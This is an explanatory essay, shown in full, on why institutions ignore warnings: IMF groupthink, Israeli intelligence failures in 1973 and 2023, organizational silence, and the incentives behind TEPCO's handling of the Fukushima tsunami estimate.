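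Other staff had doubts but kept them quiet, mostly for reasons unrelated to harmony. Several senior staff told the evaluators that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff also saw that nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. Those who covered large countries expected management to side with the government in a dispute, and one said of the most powerful member countries that "you're owned by these governments". The evaluators found no overt American pressure to change the IMF's messages about the United States, so staff may have censored themselves.

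The IMF also had trouble combining what its departments knew. Its *Global Financial Stability Report* identified many of the risks that later materialized, though in general terms. In a survey, nearly half of the respondents from departments covering individual countries said they seldom or never used the report. Comments from reviewers in other departments usually arrived too late to change a report.

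The IMF's better record with emerging economies is the most revealing evidence. After the crises of the 1990s, it began a regular exercise to identify which of them were vulnerable. Using data from September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF program as having medium or high vulnerability. The IMF had left out advanced economies, and some senior staff said that telling those governments they were on the list would have been uncomfortable. The same IMF unit covered Ireland and the United Kingdom, but it raised risks with Ireland that it did not discuss with the United Kingdom. A general habit of conformity would have affected the IMF's work on all of these countries, so deference to powerful governments and the belief that rich countries were safe explain the difference better.

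The evaluators drew on internal documents, interviews, focus groups and workshops with staff, board members, national officials and outsiders. They treated agreement between sources as confirmation and discarded unusual views unless they found further evidence. This helps keep one person's grudge from skewing the findings. But most interviewees had lived through the same crisis and read the same explanations of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The evaluators acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight and that their ranking of causes rested on "subjective judgments".

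A survey for a separate evaluation of the IMF's research is less open to this objection, because it did not ask people to explain the crisis. Most staff who responded said their conclusions had to agree with the IMF's views. Academics and national officials also thought the research reached predetermined conclusions, according to Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011).

### What inquiries establish when they write "groupthink"

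The IMF's evaluators established that staff shared a mistaken belief, that some colleagues contradicted it in writing, and that dissent appeared to put careers at risk. They did not establish that a wish for agreement caused the failure, and would have needed different evidence to do so. Other official investigators have also used the term "groupthink", including the UK Covid-19 Inquiry and the Senate committee that examined the Iraq weapons estimate. The political scientist Paul 't Hart warned in 1991 that careless use would make it a convenient label that explained and predicted very little.

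An inquiry can explain more exactly why a warning was dismissed if it has minutes, drafts and private notes from before the event. If people wrote down doubts that they never voiced, investigators can ask what they were afraid of. If they feared for their careers, the organization needs different rules on promotion and blame. If they were reluctant to upset colleagues, the case is much closer to what Janis described. If people expressed as much confidence in their private notes as in the meetings, they all believed the same thing, and encouraging them to speak up would have produced more agreement. If one person's files contain a decisive fact that never reached the minutes, that suggests a hidden profile, in which members don't share information that only they hold. And if someone raised the warning and the leader overruled it for political reasons, as Kramer's reading of Kennedy implies,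 the group heard the warning but the leader had other priorities.

Investigators also need a comparison, because self-censorship and pressure on dissenters occur in plenty of meetings that end well. Janis used the missile crisis for this, and the IMF's evaluators used the emerging economies. An inquiry could look for the same symptoms in another decision by the same people, preferably one that went well.

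## Why do specific warnings fail to reach or persuade those in charge?

Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise when they attacked on 6 October 1973, during the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, and Hamas did the same when its gunmen broke out of Gaza on 7 October 2023. Before each attack, someone well below the top of Israeli intelligence had described the danger in writing. Their reports, and the replies they got, show where each warning stopped and give some idea why.

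### The war of October 1973

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the 1967 war. Israeli military intelligence firmly believed that Egypt would not go to war to regain it until Egypt had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and cripple its main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the 1973 war, called these beliefs "the conception".

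This belief came from good sources and had seemed correct for several years. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat changed his strategy to a limited war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the Sinai under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and so force negotiations over the rest. He no longer needed the air power that Israel was watching for.

Israeli officers could imagine an Arab attack in 1973 but did not think the Arabs were serious about launching one. By the middle of that year they knew almost all of the Arab war plans, including which two Egyptian armies would cross the Suez Canal, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*. When Egypt massed an unprecedented force by the canal that autumn, they took it for an exercise like earlier ones, and they thought Syria's deployment was defensive. On 5 October Eli Zeira, the head of military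 intelligence, told the General Staff that the chance of an imminent war was "lower than low", The Times of Israel reports. That night an Egyptian agent warned the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and at about 4:30 a.m. Zeira reported that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at 2 p.m., before the army could call up its reserves properly.

By 1 October, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence department of Southern Command, which faced Egypt, suspected that the exercise might be cover for an attack, and he argued this in two reports that week. His superior, David Gedalia, accepted headquarters' view that it was only an exercise and did not send the reports on. The Commission later sought the dismissal of Gedalia, Zeira and two other intelligence officers, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Intelligence officers in the navy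 and in Northern Command also thought the enemy was preparing for war. Later research suggests that by 5 October five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria at headquarters thought war certain or highly likely, but the generals and ministers who received headquarters' official estimate did not know that.

Zeira had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way. The Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had relied on the promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for stopping both enemies with regular troops alone.

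Much of the leaders' confidence came from secret listening devices in Egypt, which they considered an insurance policy. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that at a meeting on 5 October the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, asked whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. David Elazar, the chief of staff, testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. Zeira says they ran for more than nine hours before noon that Friday and picked up nothing of value, and the historian Yigal Kipnis also thinks they were on. Even if they were, they had been off for most of the week, so the quiet lines were much weaker evidence than the generals thought.

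Israel failed mainly at the second of the four steps, because the people who wrote the official estimate did not believe the attack would come. The Commission also found a failure at the fourth step. It thought Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, and an extensive one on Friday even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. The armies facing Israel were already at full alert, which was reason enough to recommend both call-ups even if he did not think war was likely.

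The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* criticizes the Commission for blaming soldiers and sparing politicians. Kipnis also puts more of the blame on Dayan and Prime Minister Golda Meir, because he thinks they expected Sadat to try secret diplomacy first. If he is right, a better intelligence estimate might have changed less than the Commission assumed. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) also doubts that an earlier warning would have helped Israel in the first battles, citing a senior officer's account of how badly its counterattacks went.

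### The attack of 7 October 2023

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack of 7 October. The investigation, also published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, describes a document of about 40 pages that Israeli officials code-named Jericho Wall. The plan called for Hamas to open with a barrage of rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns on the border, break through at 60 points and storm the base of the division that guarded Gaza. Hamas followed the plan closely, and about 1,200 people died.

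The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, knew of some version of the plan in 2018 but did not consider it a realistic threat, Michigan Public (2025) reports. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes the 2018 material as more conceptual than the version military intelligence obtained in May 2022. According to the German broadcaster DW, the military's inquiry found that military intelligence was unaware of the plan in May 2021, so the 2018 material may not have circulated widely.

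On 6 July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote to other intelligence experts about a Hamas exercise in which dozens of commandos rehearsed shooting down aircraft and taking over a kibbutz and a military training base. She said the exercise closely followed Jericho Wall, which she called "a plan designed to start a war". A colonel in the Gaza division praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and wrote, "In short, let's wait patiently." Some colleagues supported her, and she reminded them of the 1973 war.

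The colonel had some grounds for doubt. Armies write many plans that they never use, and Israeli officials thought Hamas might manage to send a few dozen men. Hamas had also negotiated for permits for Palestinians to work in Israel, which officials took as a sign that it did not want a war. The analyst had not predicted an imminent attack or questioned the common belief that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, did not want one. But she had shown that Hamas was becoming able to carry out the plan, and officials had dismissed it mainly on the grounds that Hamas could not. The colonel could have responded by naming what else Hamas would have to do for him to ask for more troops.

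In February 2025, the Israeli military released findings from its own inquiries into the October 7 attack. According to FDD (2025), a research institute in Washington, intelligence officers had believed that the fighting of May 2021 had deterred Hamas from a ground invasion and that Sinwar was a pragmatist, so they concentrated on Iran and on Hezbollah in Lebanon. The military now estimates that about 5,500 attackers entered Israel (JNS, *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*). The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission had already made three of the main findings: Israel had underestimated the enemy, missed the warning signs and been unready to fight.

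Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, first heard of Jericho Wall after the war had begun, Ynet reports, although he had previously headed both military intelligence and Southern Command. According to later findings reported by Israel National News, Southern Command failed, particularly over Jericho Wall, and the Operations Directorate did not prepare for a surprise war.

The military had an interest in how these inquiries turned out, and Shoval (2025), in *The verdict is clear*, reports criticism that the chief of staff was essentially investigating himself. But an army protecting its reputation is unlikely to invent the finding that its officers had the enemy's plan and dismissed it, so that finding is credible. The inquiries are weaker evidence on how to divide the blame between generals and politicians.

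Israel had passed the first step years before the attack. The Shin Bet and the Gaza division failed at the second because they thought Hamas could not or would not carry out the plan. Israel failed at the third by giving priority to Iran and Hezbollah. Halevi could not judge the plan because nobody had told him about it. In 1973, by contrast, the whole leadership had watched the enemy armies gather and had argued about what those armies were doing.

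### How an assumption absorbs contrary evidence

Officers in both cases fitted each new sign into what they already believed. This can be reasonable, because a sign is evidence of a coming war only if it is more likely before a war than at other times. Suppose an analyst gives war a 5 percent chance. She thinks troops are certain to mass at the canal if war is coming, and 90 percent likely to if Egypt is only holding an exercise. By Bayes' rule, seeing the troops should raise her estimate to just 5.5 percent. Egypt held its exercise so that its preparations for war would look ordinary.

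Other signs were harder to explain away. Late on 4 October 1973, Israel learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria. Zeira called the evacuation the most problematic and serious development, but still did not expect an attack. Someone can take every piece of evidence into account and remain badly wrong if they start out too sure, as some invented numbers show. Suppose such an evacuation had a 50 percent chance of happening before a war and a 1 percent chance during an exercise. The analyst's estimate should then jump to about 75 percent, but a colleague who had started at 1 in 1,000 would reach only about 5 percent after the same two signs.

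Assumptions also affect what an agency looks for. Bar (2024) argues in *7 October* that analysts' worldview determines what intelligence they ask for, and that the results then confirm it. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios because it considered that a waste of effort. In 1973 several officers asked Zeira to switch on the listening devices. According to the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, he refused partly because he feared losing them and partly because he was convinced there would be no war.

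Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, recommends that agencies state their assumptions explicitly, so that someone will notice when the facts contradict them. Israeli officers could already state the conception precisely. They needed Shlaim's further advice to keep revising it, in particular by asking whether Sadat still thought he needed the aircraft.

### Turner's incubation period

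Agencies also miss warnings because different units hold different parts of the evidence. The sociologist Barry Turner described this in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on official British accident reports. He found that disasters usually had a long "incubation period", during which events that conflicted with people's beliefs about the hazard built up, and nobody noticed them or understood how they fitted together.

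One of Turner's main cases was the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school from waste on the hill above it. Turner observed that organizations tend to dismiss complaints from outsiders because they assume their own staff know more. He also described "decoy" problems, which people deal with while a worse one grows. Some residents there thought the danger came from the finest, wettest waste, and felt reassured when the Board agreed to stop tipping it.

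In September 1973, Israel's air force shot down twelve Syrian planes, and Israeli leaders then read the Syrian build-up as preparation for revenge. The expected reprisal acted as something like a decoy. Hezbollah may have played a similar part in 2023, though it was also a serious threat.

Information was also split between headquarters and the commands in 1973. The officers in the navy and Northern Command who expected war did not see the most secret reports. Northern Command's intelligence officer did not know that King Hussein of Jordan had personally warned Meir. Headquarters had the secret reports but showed little interest in what the commands thought. The Agranat Commission blamed the government's reliance on assessments from military intelligence alone, and recommended that Mossad and the Foreign Ministry write their own. Having a second agency did not help before October 2023, when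 the Shin Bet and military intelligence both discounted Hamas's plans, much as the FAA and the CIA had shared a mistaken belief about hijackers.

### Employees who keep quiet

Some warnings never reach those in charge because employees say nothing, even about problems that many of them can see. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argue that this silence begins with managers who fear criticism and believe that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for staff to report problems. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The article proposes this theory but does not test it.

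James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied the employees' side in 2011, using interviews at a large company followed by surveys. They found that people followed rules about speaking up that they took for granted:

- Don't criticize something the boss may have helped to create.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
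- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly reported keeping quiet more often, even after the researchers accounted for other known influences. This correlation is based on self-reports, so it does not prove that the beliefs cause the silence. The second rule, about having solid data, is a particular problem for warnings because solid data about a disaster are often unavailable until it happens.

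The best-known Israeli warnings failed even though the people who gave them spoke up. Siman-Tov wrote two reports, and the Unit 8200 analyst argued with a colonel by email. Silence may explain what happened further up, where Gedalia kept Siman-Tov's reports to himself and the doubts of most senior analysts did not reach Elazar. But Gedalia and the analysts may have kept quiet for reasons other than fear. Gedalia seems to have sincerely believed headquarters, and some analysts may have thought Zeira was entitled to settle the estimate.

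### When warnings persuade

The political scientists Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat warning as a form of persuasion in *Warning about War* (2019). They examine warnings given to governments and international organizations before conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. They consider the warner's conduct as well as the recipient's, whereas other writers on ignored warnings usually blame the recipient. A warning is more likely to persuade if the warner has standing with the recipient, the recipient is ready to hear it, and the message points to an action.

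The Egyptian agent's warning on the night before the 1973 war met all three conditions. Israeli leaders had valued his reports for years, the Soviet evacuation had already worried them, and a war expected the next day left little doubt about what to do. Meir approved full mobilization the next morning. Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in a regional command, had none of the agent's standing with Israeli leaders.

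Yoel Ben-Porat, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, had standing and proposed an action, but he still failed. According to his testimony in Cohen (2014), he told Zeira that he accepted the view that Egypt was holding an exercise, but asked to call up 100 to 150 reservists to help test it in case it was wrong. Zeira refused, saying that the task of intelligence was to "protect the nerves of the country". The request was small, and Zeira could have granted it without changing his mind about the war. Even a well-made warning can apparently fail if the recipient is unwilling to check it.

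As the New York Times reported them, the emails of July 2023 included neither a date for an attack nor a request for a particular measure, which made it easier for the colonel to suggest waiting. A far more urgent email came from Unit 8200 in late September or early October. In it, a Sergeant "V" told the Gaza division's intelligence chief and other senior officers that Hamas had practiced Jericho Wall, that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", and that the time had come to warn the nation, according to IDA, an American defense research institute. The army did not send significant reinforcements. During a telephone assessment at 3 a.m. on 7 October, the head of Southern Command was still repeating mistaken assumptions about Hamas's state of alert, according to Ynet.

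### Warnings that people heeded, and attacks that did not come

Like Vaughan's study of Challenger, most of this research starts from disasters, so it cannot show how often a warning is ignored and no disaster follows. Turner read accident inquiries, and all the conflicts in *Warning about War* took place. Shlaim thinks hindsight also led the Agranat Commission to pay too little attention to signs that pointed away from war, some of which the Arabs had planted.

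Egypt had also seemed to be preparing for war in the spring of 1973, and military intelligence called war very unlikely. Elazar took the danger seriously, and the government mobilized some reservists at great cost, but no war came. Yona Bendman, who headed the Egyptian desk, testified that judging the spring build-up correctly had given him confidence in October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*. But Sadat had intended to attack in May. He postponed the war because Syria was waiting for Soviet weapons, not for the reasons behind military intelligence's forecast.

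Ynet reports that Hamas also planned to attack in autumn 2022 and at Passover in 2023, but postponed both times. An analyst who predicted either attack would have seemed to raise a false alarm, as Elazar did in the spring of 1973.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), the political scientist Erik Dahl studied successes as well as failures, including terrorist plots that the authorities stopped. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers worked out where and roughly when Japan would attack and Admiral Nimitz acted on it. Dahl concluded that general warnings are common but rarely lead to action, and that prevention usually takes precise information about a particular attack and leaders who are willing to listen. The two Israeli cases fit this quite well. Precise information often comes late, as it did in 1973, which is discouraging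 for anyone who wants to warn of a distant danger.

In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened, without choosing cases by their outcome. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was too little confidence, especially in the forecasts that mattered most for policy. Few of these forecasts can have concerned anything as rare as a surprise attack, and Mandel and Barnes did not examine whether ministers believed them. Still, the results are evidence against the impression that intelligence analysts are usually as wrong, or as certain, as Zeira was.

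Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the Gaza division, listing the plans and exercises that analysts flagged over the years, how officers responded, and what Hamas did next. Jericho Wall was one of several versions of Hamas attack plans that Israel had collected. In a 2016 memo based on an earlier version, the Defense Ministry wrote that Hamas might take hostages and occupy Israeli communities. An officer who read Jericho Wall in 2022 could reasonably have remembered that no invasion had followed the earlier plan.

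## Who pays for preparing, and who pays for not preparing?

Most of the explanations so far concern people who never heard of a danger or did not think it was real, but leaders can also believe a warning and still be personally better off not acting on it. Preparation costs money now, nobody can see what it prevented if it works, and a rare disaster will probably happen during someone else's term. This incentive explanation applies to the third and fourth steps, ranking a scenario and acting on it.

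The rule for preparing counts everybody's losses, but the person deciding may bear only a few of them. Take again the £100 billion disaster with a 1 percent yearly chance, and suppose a company could prevent it one time in five by spending £50 million a year. The measure is worth £200 million a year to society. But if the company is worth £10 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that, so the measure is worth only £20 million a year to them, and they could decide against it even if they knew the odds exactly.

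### What voters reward

Politicians answer to voters, and *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested what American voters reward. The study matched each county's federal disaster spending with its votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It divided the spending into relief and preparedness. Relief was mostly payments after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, while preparedness included flood control, training and planning for hurricanes. The study compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

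Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

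Yet preparedness seems to have been very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. The extra spending, about $6.7 million, avoided about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar. When they included savings in later cycles, their estimate rose to about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 percent interest and protection that wears out by 6 percent a year.

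That figure is a rough estimate. The margin of error on the 0.105 percent alone means it could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. It is also an average, and the next project would probably save less than the ones governments had already chosen.

The finding about votes also has limits. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past support, but an administration might also have sent money where it was already gaining ground. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris, so they may simply have liked receiving checks. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the study could not properly test whether checks for preparedness would have won votes.

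Preparedness projects that started and finished within one term earned no votes either, so credit going to the wrong president does not seem to be the reason. Relief does not always win votes, though. The government delivered more than $94.8 billion in relief after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections.

### Do voters oppose prevention?

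Voters may want prevention even if they fail to reward it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent would prioritize prevention over relief, while 20 percent preferred relief. They also asked about a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

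Respondents learned what this governor had done from the survey, but real voters rarely hear about a flood-control grant. Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved 82 percent of the 11 prevention measures that state legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75 percent of all measures put there by legislatures. The sample is so small that one more defeat would have put the approval rate for prevention measures below 75 percent.

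Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Participants chose between imaginary candidates with different flood policies. They gave candidates more credit for trying to provide relief than for trying to prepare. But when they learned that preparation had worked, they valued it about as much as relief, so they apparently favored relief because they doubted that preparation would work.

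These results are fairly consistent with each other. Politicians get little credit for preparing because voters don't hear about it or can't tell whether it worked. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief, so neglecting prevention may not win politicians the votes they expect.

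### Fukushima Daiichi

Companies answer to regulators, shareholders and courts instead of voters. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

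TEPCO had built the reactors on ground 10 meters above sea level, after digging away a much higher bluff. In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody knew of an earlier one. It estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20 percent for the whole trench and about 6 percent for any particular stretch.

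In 2006 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told power companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. As part of this work, a TEPCO subsidiary modeled an earthquake off Fukushima in spring 2008, similar to the one that devastated the coast further north in 1896. It calculated that the tsunami could reach about 15.7 meters at the site, well above the ground the reactors stood on.

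That June, engineers took the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. They thought a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study which earthquakes the company should assume, and to leave the plant's defenses as they were in the meantime. The society had written the industry's method for estimating tsunamis, and many members of its tsunami committee worked for power companies. It had not finished the study when the tsunami came. TEPCO told NISA about the 15.7-meter estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

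The parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident interviewed 1,167 people and concluded that both TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power (National Diet of Japan, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012). NISA also knew that TEPCO had prepared nothing for this, but gave it no specific instructions.

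The inquiry called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It thought TEPCO resisted new rules because they would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Both the regulators and the industry had assured the public that the plants were safe, and a major upgrade would have suggested otherwise. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had started revising its emergency guidelines in 2006 but feared that extra precautions would alarm residents and turn them against a plutonium fuel project.

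The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, instead blamed Japanese culture in his foreword, including "reflexive obedience" and "groupism". He thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. Culture is a weak explanation, because a power company in any country could want to avoid shutdowns and lawsuits, and Japanese engineers at two other plants on the same coast had prepared better.

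### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicenter and was hit by a wave of about 13 meters. The company had built it 14.8 meters above sea level, but the earthquake lowered the ground by about a meter, leaving a margin of less than a meter. Seawater got into one reactor building's basement and damaged some cooling equipment, but all three reactors shut down safely. Hundreds of local people who had lost their homes took shelter at the plant.

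When Tohoku Electric chose the site's height in the late 1960s, it estimated that the largest tsunami would be only about 3 meters high. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company who advised on the plans, reportedly insisted on higher ground because he knew about the region's past tsunamis.

Onagawa shows that a Japanese power company could build for a wave that size, but it is not closely comparable to TEPCO's 2008 decision. Onagawa's coast had a much worse record of tsunamis, which made the danger easier to believe. It is also far cheaper to build high than to add height later. When Tohoku Electric raised its estimate to 13.6 meters in 2002, it did not have to build anything. TEPCO would have had to admit that its reactors stood below the expected water level if it accepted 15.7 meters.

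The Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, is a better comparison because its owner had to improve an existing plant. After the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, Japan Atomic Power raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 meters. The tsunami reached about 5.4 meters. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, and water disabled one of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators, but the other two kept running. Raising the wall was a much smaller job than protecting Fukushima Daiichi would have been, so this case shows what a company did when acting on a new estimate was cheap.

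### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have mostly rejected the view that TEPCO's executives should have foreseen the disaster. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them, including Muto, of professional negligence causing death and injury. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another executive on 5 March 2025, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group. The third, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died.

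Shareholders had more success at first. They sued the executives on the company's behalf, arguing that TEPCO could have prevented the disaster with measures such as an emergency power source on higher ground (TerraDaily, *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned*, 2025). In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The judges found it reasonable for Muto to ask for a further study, but not to leave the plant unprotected while he waited for it.

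The Tokyo High Court overturned that order on 6 June 2025. It found that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* adds that the court thought the data available to the executives had given them no sense of urgency. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that by that reasoning nobody could be liable for any safety negligence, because scientists still cannot predict earthquakes and tsunamis. The shareholders planned to appeal.

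The courts disagreed partly because they considered different precautions. The judges in the 2019 criminal trial thought that the only sure way to prevent the accident was to stop the reactors, and that the government's 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to require that. The civil judges in 2022 considered making the buildings watertight, which much weaker evidence would justify. The acquittal therefore does not show that doing nothing was sensible.

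Acting on the 2008 estimate might not have prevented the accident. In a separate case against the state in June 2022, most of the Supreme Court judges thought a seawall based on the estimate would have failed, because the earthquake was far larger than assumed and the water came over a different side of the site. The protection from watertight doors would have depended less on the wave's direction.

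### Deliberate ignorance

A company that studies a danger may have to tell its regulator, spend money, and later explain in court why it did not spend more. It can avoid all this by not studying the danger. In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call this deliberate ignorance, which they define as a conscious choice not to seek or use information.

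In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. About 74 percent chose the equal split. In another version, the $6 option was equally likely to be bad or good for the stranger, and participants could click a button to find out which for free. About 44 percent did not click. Many people were apparently fair only when they could not avoid knowing how their choice affected the stranger. When the $6 option was the harmful one, 63 percent took it, compared with 26 percent when everyone knew the consequences.

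Courts can make ignorance less attractive by asking what a company should have known. If they punish only the executives who commissioned a study and ignored it, other executives will learn not to commission one. American law also has a doctrine of willful blindness. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court held that it applies to people who believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it.

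TEPCO had made the calculation but kept the result provisional, so the figure had no official consequences. A document for a meeting at the plant in September 2008 described tsunami measures as "unavoidable", and the organizers collected the copies afterwards, though companies often restrict preliminary figures for innocent reasons. The parliamentary inquiry also found that TEPCO's list of risks included lost public trust and reactors running less often, but never a severe accident. TEPCO explained that the plant department handled nuclear safety, so the central risk meetings did not record it. This arrangement meant that senior managers could review the company's risks without discussing a severe accident, which was the worst of them.

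### Was it incentives or disbelief?

Executives who honestly doubt a warning and executives who do not want to pay to act on it may both ask for another study. An observer can try to tell them apart by checking whether their doubts depend on the cost. Kazuhiko Yamashita, who led TEPCO's work on earthquake safety, told prosecutors that managers had been ready to use the 2002 assessment until they saw the 15.7-meter estimate. He said they then worried about the expense and about having to shut down the reactors during the work. If he was right, their doubts began when they saw what acting on the estimate would cost. The executives denied this account at their trial.

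Executives also had real grounds for doubt. The government's earthquake headquarters had given its own probability estimate for this kind of earthquake a low reliability rating, and the national disaster council had left an earthquake off Fukushima out of its plans. The lack of cheap precautions is also consistent with disbelief, since executives who expected a flood would surely have wanted watertight doors. But a visible precaution could have hurt the company if residents and their lawyers treated it as an admission that the plant was unsafe.

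TEPCO's fate is evidence that its executives did not expect the tsunami soon. The accident ruined the company, and the government took control of it in 2012. But the executives could have accepted the 2002 assessment and still felt no urgency. A 6 percent chance over 30 years is about 0.2 percent a year, so an executive with five years left could be 99 percent sure of retiring first. The government later put the cost of the accident at more than 20 trillion yen, and a 0.2 percent chance of that is an expected loss of about 40 billion yen a year. TEPCO could not have known the total in 2008, and most earthquakes on that stretch would have produced a lower wave. But even if the real chance was a tenth as high, some waterproofing would probably have been worth buying.

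The clearest evidence of an incentive problem concerns the regulators. According to the National Diet of Japan's inquiry, NISA told power companies that they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write a report explaining why. If the regulators had honestly judged the risk to be negligible, they would not have needed to ask the companies for reasons.

NISA and TEPCO also seem to have required less evidence for reassuring conclusions than for expensive ones. In March 2008 TEPCO submitted an interim report stating that one of its Fukushima reactors met the new earthquake standard. NISA accepted the report the next year, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other installations important to safety. A few months after submitting that report, TEPCO decided that the tsunami estimate needed years of further study. The people involved may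 have been sincere both times, because it is easy to find fault with a calculation when acting on it would cost tens of billions of yen.

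## What do senior leaders say about events they failed to foresee?

TEPCO's executives explained their decisions at a criminal trial, where an admission could have sent them to prison. Leaders may be franker when they won't be named. In 2015 Nik Gowing, a former BBC World News presenter, and Chris Langdon, a former television producer who had run a think tank, asked sixty senior people why so many events were taking governments and companies by surprise. The Chartered Institute of Management Accountants (CIMA), which helped fund the work, published Gowing and Langdon's interim report, *Thinking the Unthinkable*, in 2016.

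### Sixty private interviews

Gowing and Langdon had hoped for fifteen interviews but got sixty between February and July 2015, all with current or recently retired leaders in business, government, the armed forces and humanitarian organizations. They met each leader alone rather than in a panel, partly because they thought leaders would be less frank in front of each other. Each meeting lasted up to 90 minutes, and they promised not to reveal that it had happened. A few leaders later agreed to go on the record. Gowing and Langdon also collected views from outsiders, including academics, advisers and people in their twenties who might become leaders.

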